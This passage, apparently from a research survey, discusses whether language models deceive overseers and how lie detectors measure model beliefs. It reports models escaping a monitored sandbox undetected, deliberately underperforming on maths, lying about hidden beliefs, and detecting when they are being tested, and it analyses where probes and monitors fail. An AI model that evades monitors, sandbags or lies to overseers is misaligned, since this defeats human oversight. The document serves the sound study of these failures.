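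Models may also reason about their overseers without writing anything down. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model could manage only problems that would take about 6 minutes. In another test, AISI asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox (a restricted computing environment) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them. Avoiding an alarm is easier for a model that can predict what the monitor will think, but a model could also succeed by choosing inconspicuous actions without representing the monitor. Taylor,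 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report these findings in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* and conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

How often a model suspects it is being tested matters less to the overseer than whether it suspects this more often in tests than in real use. If a model thought it might be in a test in 96% of tests and 96% of ordinary tasks, the suspicion alone would give it no reason to behave differently in the two. If the second figure were 5%, good behaviour in tests might depend on a belief that is usually absent in real use. Developers can check whether behaviour depends on the belief by changing the belief while keeping the task the same, for example by removing the signs of a test or suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. cheema calls a model *evaluation-invariant*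 if it behaves identically either way. Such a model's test results remain informative even if it recognises every test.

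## Measuring what a model itself believes

Only the system's own belief, B_A p, separates a lie from an honest error, so determining which failure formula a language model's report satisfies requires a way to identify what the model believes. A lie detector is meant to provide this, but developers must first test it on reports they already know are lies or honest answers. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence, at least for *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to cause false beliefs to achieve some goal.

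### Three levels of deception

Smith and colleagues adapt a classification of deception from research on animals. In *passive* deception, an animal misleads others without doing anything. A stick insect, for example, looks like a twig. *Conditioned* deception is only a reflex or a learned habit triggered by circumstances, as when an opossum plays dead. In *tactical* deception, an agent acts in order to affect someone else's mind, as when a poker player bluffs so that an opponent will believe the player's hand is strong and fold.

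Only tactical deception requires a belief about another's belief, such as B_A B_O p.

It is often hard to tell from a single act whether an agent is using another's beliefs or acting from habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be exploiting its owner's belief that it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is the better explanation.

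The same doubt arises about a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised explicit mentions of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was narrow, but they would want more experiments before labelling the example.

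### Role-play and changed beliefs

Researchers often get models to lie by giving them a fictional role. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House after a security incident. The President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it wrote the answer as a scene that described the agent's posture and gaze. MASK would label this dishonest, but Gemini may have taken the prompt as a writing exercise, and a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue is not lying to the reader. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. If Gemini was writing fiction, the first part of the formula for a lie, S_A p, is false, because the model asserted nothing to the person it was talking to.

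Other prompts may change the belief itself. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini was very hard to talk out of that claim. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues infer that the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its answer was an honest error, and a researcher who labelled it a lie would be assuming that Gemini still held a belief measured in a different conversation. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model keeping up a lie would also be hard to talk out of it.

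Some apparent lies come from conflicting instructions. When a user told Gemma 3 27B that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon and demanded a single letter in reply, Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to obstruct the user. A model that intended the user to believe the wrong answer would not have added the explanation.

### Ways around the labelling problem

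A detector could avoid judging intentions by flagging any statement the model believes to be false (S_A p ∧ B_A ¬p). Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and the detector would catch every strategic lie. But it would miss half-truths, and because the formula still contains the model's belief, role-play and changed beliefs cause the same problems as before.

The model's written reasoning can provide clearer labels. If a model writes that it knows the answer and will deny it, few people would dispute that the denial is a lie. But researchers who rely on this will label as honest every lie the model does not write about. They then cannot tell whether a detector finds lies in general or only the lies that models write about. Smith and colleagues considered the method sound for the models of 2025, which needed written reasoning for complicated plans. It has since become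 less reliable because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra can solve much harder problems without writing anything down.

Developers can also try to train a known belief into a model, for example with documents from a fictional world in which some claim is true. This training sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible, so they still have to check that the model came to believe the claim, using the same methods as for any other belief.

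An agent's actions can also be evidence of what it believes. When a chatbot contradicts itself, there may be no other evidence of which statement it believes. But if an agent reports that the software is installed and then secretly tries to install it again, the attempt is evidence that it doesn't believe its report. This inference depends on knowing what the agent wants. Observers can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its behaviour. With language models, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, as they were for the agent that deleted an error message.

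A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues do not rule this out, but nobody can check it without examples of strategic lies. Without that check, developers would have little basis for a decision as serious as withdrawing a model that a detector had flagged.

### Thirteen models with a hidden belief

In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compare two kinds of lie. They combined written reasoning with special training to obtain lies they could label with more confidence.

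For the first kind, they prompted 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to answer trivia questions honestly or dishonestly. They used 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, for reasons such as pressure, role-play or a direct instruction. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and took a correct answer as evidence that the model believed it.

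For the second kind, they trained 13 *model organisms*, models with a deliberately induced bad behaviour. They applied seven designs to two versions of Qwen and dropped one combination that did not lie consistently. In one design, the model believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine form of the verb. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it does but should deny it, then tells the user that it has no information. In another design, the model deliberately makes mistakes on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages.

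The researchers discarded any answer where the belief did not appear in the model's reasoning. But they had trained the models on such reasoning, so the models might only have been repeating it. To check for this, they also set new tasks where the belief mattered but the question did not mention it. The gender models acted on their belief in 60% of cases with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the new questions. By comparison, an organism from an earlier study, trained to treat the user as female, assumed the user was male 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven earlier families of organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

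They then tested four detectors. The first was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's reasoning and answer but not the system prompt. The other three did not use the reasoning:

- The **Apollo probe** reads the model's activations during its answer. Its training data are true and false statements that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest.
- The **Did-You-Lie probe** asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations at the "yes" or "no".
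- The **unrelated-questions classifier** asks 50 yes-or-no questions about other things and uses the probabilities that the model gives to each reply.

The table shows their median results. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. *AUROC* is the chance that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 on both.

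| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. On prompted lies, all four detectors did better with more capable models, but nobody has shown that this is also true for trained lies.

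The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 shows that its scores still contained some information about the trained lies. Its balanced accuracy was close to guessing because its threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, was in the wrong place. A developer could choose a better threshold using known lies from the same model, but would have no such set for a model with an unknown secret.

A further test helps explain the drop. The researchers gave an untrained Qwen model the secret about the user's gender in a system prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than guessing, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its lower score.

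### Certifying a lie already requires a lie detector

The judge had an advantage in this comparison because it read the models' reasoning, and the researchers had kept only lies that were visible there. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals 60 of them. If a judge catches 54 of those 60 and no others, its measured hit rate is 90%, but it has caught only 54% of all the lies.

Selecting the test cases differently would not solve the problem. To confirm that a model is lying, someone must establish that it believes ¬p when it asserts p, which is the purpose of a lie detector. The test set can therefore contain only lies that some method has already detected, so it cannot measure how often lies escape every method.

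Cooney and colleagues reduce the circularity by confirming the belief in one setting and testing most of the detectors in another. The gender belief appears in the model's reasoning and translations, and the probes must detect it when the model denies it. This works only if the model holds the same belief in both settings, the assumption that Smith and colleagues questioned.

How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping". Suppose a model denies having the goal and a detector classifies the denial as honest. If the detector is right 82% of the time about both lies and honest denials, the chance of a lie falls below 5% only if it was below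 about 19% before the test. If the detector is right 65% of the time, the chance before the test must be below about 9%. They conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach but the weak one is still plausible.

Some earlier results were also less impressive than they looked. The Apollo probe's inventors reported in 2025 that it caught at least 96% of lies in a role-playing test while flagging only 1% of harmless answers. Their paper describes averaging the probe's scores over each answer and then setting the threshold, but their released code pooled the scores of all the individual tokens (words or parts of words). When Cooney and colleagues followed the published description, the probe caught only 73.2% of the lies, missing more than six times as many as before. Cooney and colleagues also ran an automated check on a benchmark in which models give wrong answers to dangerous questions.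 It disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies, so many of the "wrong" answers may have been right.

Newer results are better for the weak hope. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, reports that most probes for detecting sabotage by AI agents had an AUROC above 0.90 on the largest models it tested, and that almost every probe improved with model size in two model families. A probe can help catch sabotage even if the signal it reads is not a belief.

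### What the probes respond to

A probe can separate lies from honest answers using anything that differs between them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered factual questions as an ordinary assistant and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The paper counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's *default belief*, which is what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie.

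Most of the eight earlier probes did reasonably well in the first test, but a probe could succeed there by recognising the prompt, because every false answer followed a role-playing prompt and every true answer followed the ordinary one. When both kinds of answer followed the same role-playing prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.901 to 0.328, meaning it usually rated a true answer as more likely to be a lie than a false one.

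Another test checked whether probes track truth or obedience. A user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the model answers either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Almost all the earlier probes rated the obedient answer as more honest. Developers train models to be honest, so dishonest answers tend to break rules, and the probes had probably learned this association. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on additional examples in which the instructions demanded a false answer, and it scored 0.976 in the shared role-playing test. They expect other misleading cues to remain. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe was nearly perfect in all three tests of specific cues but scored 0.171 in the role-playing test.

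*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists other cues that researchers have found probes to rely on, including negation, writing style and how probable a text is. It also notes that probes do worse on text the model did not write. This may explain part of the drop in the shared role-playing test, where the model would not have given the true answers itself.

Even the improved probe may not measure belief. Von Klinski and colleagues removed every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so their data, like the stories about Noor's milk, cannot separate p from B_A p. Questions on which the model believes a wrong answer would separate them, but its belief is hardest to establish on those questions.

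### Negation, conjunction and the axioms

Suppose that a probe does read something like belief. Researchers can then test whether what it reads satisfies the KD45 axioms.

Early probes often violated axiom D, which rules out contradictory beliefs. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann took probes trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and tested them on negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. If such a probe had read the model's beliefs correctly, the model would have believed many statements along with their negations.

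Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the fault to the model rather than the probe. They looked for a *truth direction*, a direction in the activations that separates true from false statements, using simple statements on six topics. They then tested whether the same direction worked on negated statements. It worked on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The choice of probe made little difference in the more capable models. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a far weaker standard than axiom D. A probe can rank most true statements above most false ones and still give many statements the same label as their negations.

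One study tested something close to axiom K on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on single statements also did better than chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", but on three topics they did clearly worse with "or". A believer who satisfies K would have no such difficulty, since "p or q" follows from p alone.

Passing these tests would still not show that the probe had found the model's belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that other properties are coherent too, such as being true in some other possible world or being believed by most Westerners. In the logic, another agent's beliefs also satisfy KD45, so the axioms cannot show whose beliefs a probe has found. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

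- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it is roughly consistent, covers combinations of statements, and does not change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works on every subject.
- **Use:** it guides what the model does.

Coherence corresponds to axioms K and D. Accuracy resembles T, the axiom that whatever is known is true, but accuracy applies only to easy questions. Uniformity matches the assumption that one operator, B_A, covers every statement. The use criterion has no counterpart in KD45, because KD45 does not connect beliefs with actions.

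### Does a model have one stable belief?

Models can speak for characters with opposite opinions. Axiom D would fail if one believer held both sets of opinions at once. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether playing a character changes the model's own view. The researchers had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have believed that light travels through an invisible "aether". A probe scored such statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The researchers also had the model assert a claim, then challenged the claim and counted how often the model stood by it.

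The table gives the results for three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B. *Open Character Training* is a longer procedure that teaches a model a character's outlook. *Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that develops after training on a narrow set of bad examples, here harmful medical advice.

| Training | Rise in the probe's score for false claims | Claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
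| Examples of a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

The first kind of training taught the model to play Darwin without making it share Darwin's mistakes. The model often withdrew a claim while staying in character. The character's statements do not express the model's beliefs, so they do not count against Axiom D. The other two results are harder to interpret. Character training made the model defend false claims most firmly, but it raised the probe's score less than half as much as emergent misalignment did. The ranking therefore depends on the measure, although the comparison is rough because the misaligned model was tested on different claims.

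A model's beliefs can also change during a conversation. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked small models short factual questions and varied the user's next message. Asking again or agreeing with the model almost never corrected a wrong answer. Stating the right answer often did, with or without the words "you are wrong", and stating a wrong answer often displaced a right one. Of 81 Qwen2.5-7B errors that had persisted when the question was repeated once, further repetition corrected two, a new chat corrected none, and supplying the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%. The model behaved much like the credulous hearer in the logic of announcements, who accepts whatever she is told.

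Tran also compared four measures of the model's confidence in these conversations. The model's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy did not. The probability it gave to the words of its answer often rose on the same turns. A probe trained on the model's first answers gave higher scores both when the model corrected a mistake and when it repeated one, so the probe seemed to track whether an answer would last rather than whether it was true. This probe result did not hold on new questions for most of the other models.

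The fourth measure was the probability the model gave when asked whether its answer was true. This fell by 0.85 on average when the model replaced a right answer with a user's wrong one. Since no probability exceeds 1, the model gave its new answers an average probability of at most 0.15. By this measure, it was asserting something it believed to be false, perhaps to please the user. The change of answer alone looks like an honest change of mind. Whether S_A p ∧ B_A ¬p is true therefore depends on which measure is used for B_A.

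The disagreement also bears on axioms 4 and 5, which require a believer to be right about its own opinions. If the words of an answer reveal the model's opinion, its stated confidence is often a poor guide to that opinion. Self-knowledge also varies between models. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models about four bad behaviours they had not been trained to show, such as inventing citations. Llama 3.3 70B reported these behaviours in itself in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, and two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Many earlier model organisms used Llama 3.3 70B, so a detector that asks such a model about itself may fail because the model does not know the answer.

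### Belief attribution without the axioms

Human overseers violate KD45 too, since they miss consequences of what they believe and misjudge their own opinions. People can still predict one another by talking about beliefs. Smith and colleagues apply the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view to models, which is that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief helps predict what it does. For example, a programmer who says that the model "thinks I'm using a different tool" has a useful idea of what to add to the prompt, whatever the model's activations look like.

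Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, give experimental support for a similar view. They told models, for example, that the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital. To see which answer was stronger inside the model, they copied its internal states into a separate run that put them into words, and counted mentions of "Paris" and "New York". In Gemma 3 27B, the false answer was stronger when the prompt attributed it to an encyclopedia rather than an anonymous Reddit post. Strengthening one answer's representation changed the model's final answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. Models could also often predict how strong their own representations were, a limited form of the self-knowledge in axioms 4 and 5.

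Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call both representations beliefs, although the two cities cannot both be the capital. They use "belief" for whatever guides the model's response, whether or not the model holds it to be true. Beliefs in this sense meet the standard of use but can contradict each other, which axiom D rules out, so they cannot simply replace B_A in the formula for a lie.

For oversight, it is often enough to measure what a model believes in a particular context. Let B_A p mean that the model, as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie, would consistently say p. This is close to von Klinski and colleagues' notion of default belief, and developers can measure it by asking the model. Under this definition, a model role-playing a conspiracy theorist counts as lying even if it intends no deception. Von Klinski and colleagues accept this because the user hears the same falsehood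 either way.

But this definition fails for a model that also lies when acting as an ordinary assistant. Like the two systems with identical installation records, a model that conceals a hidden goal and a model that has none may behave alike until a rare opportunity arises. Until then, developers can't check any prediction that follows from assuming the first model has the goal. They would need evidence from inside the model, but the detectors that read activations did worst on models trained to hide something.
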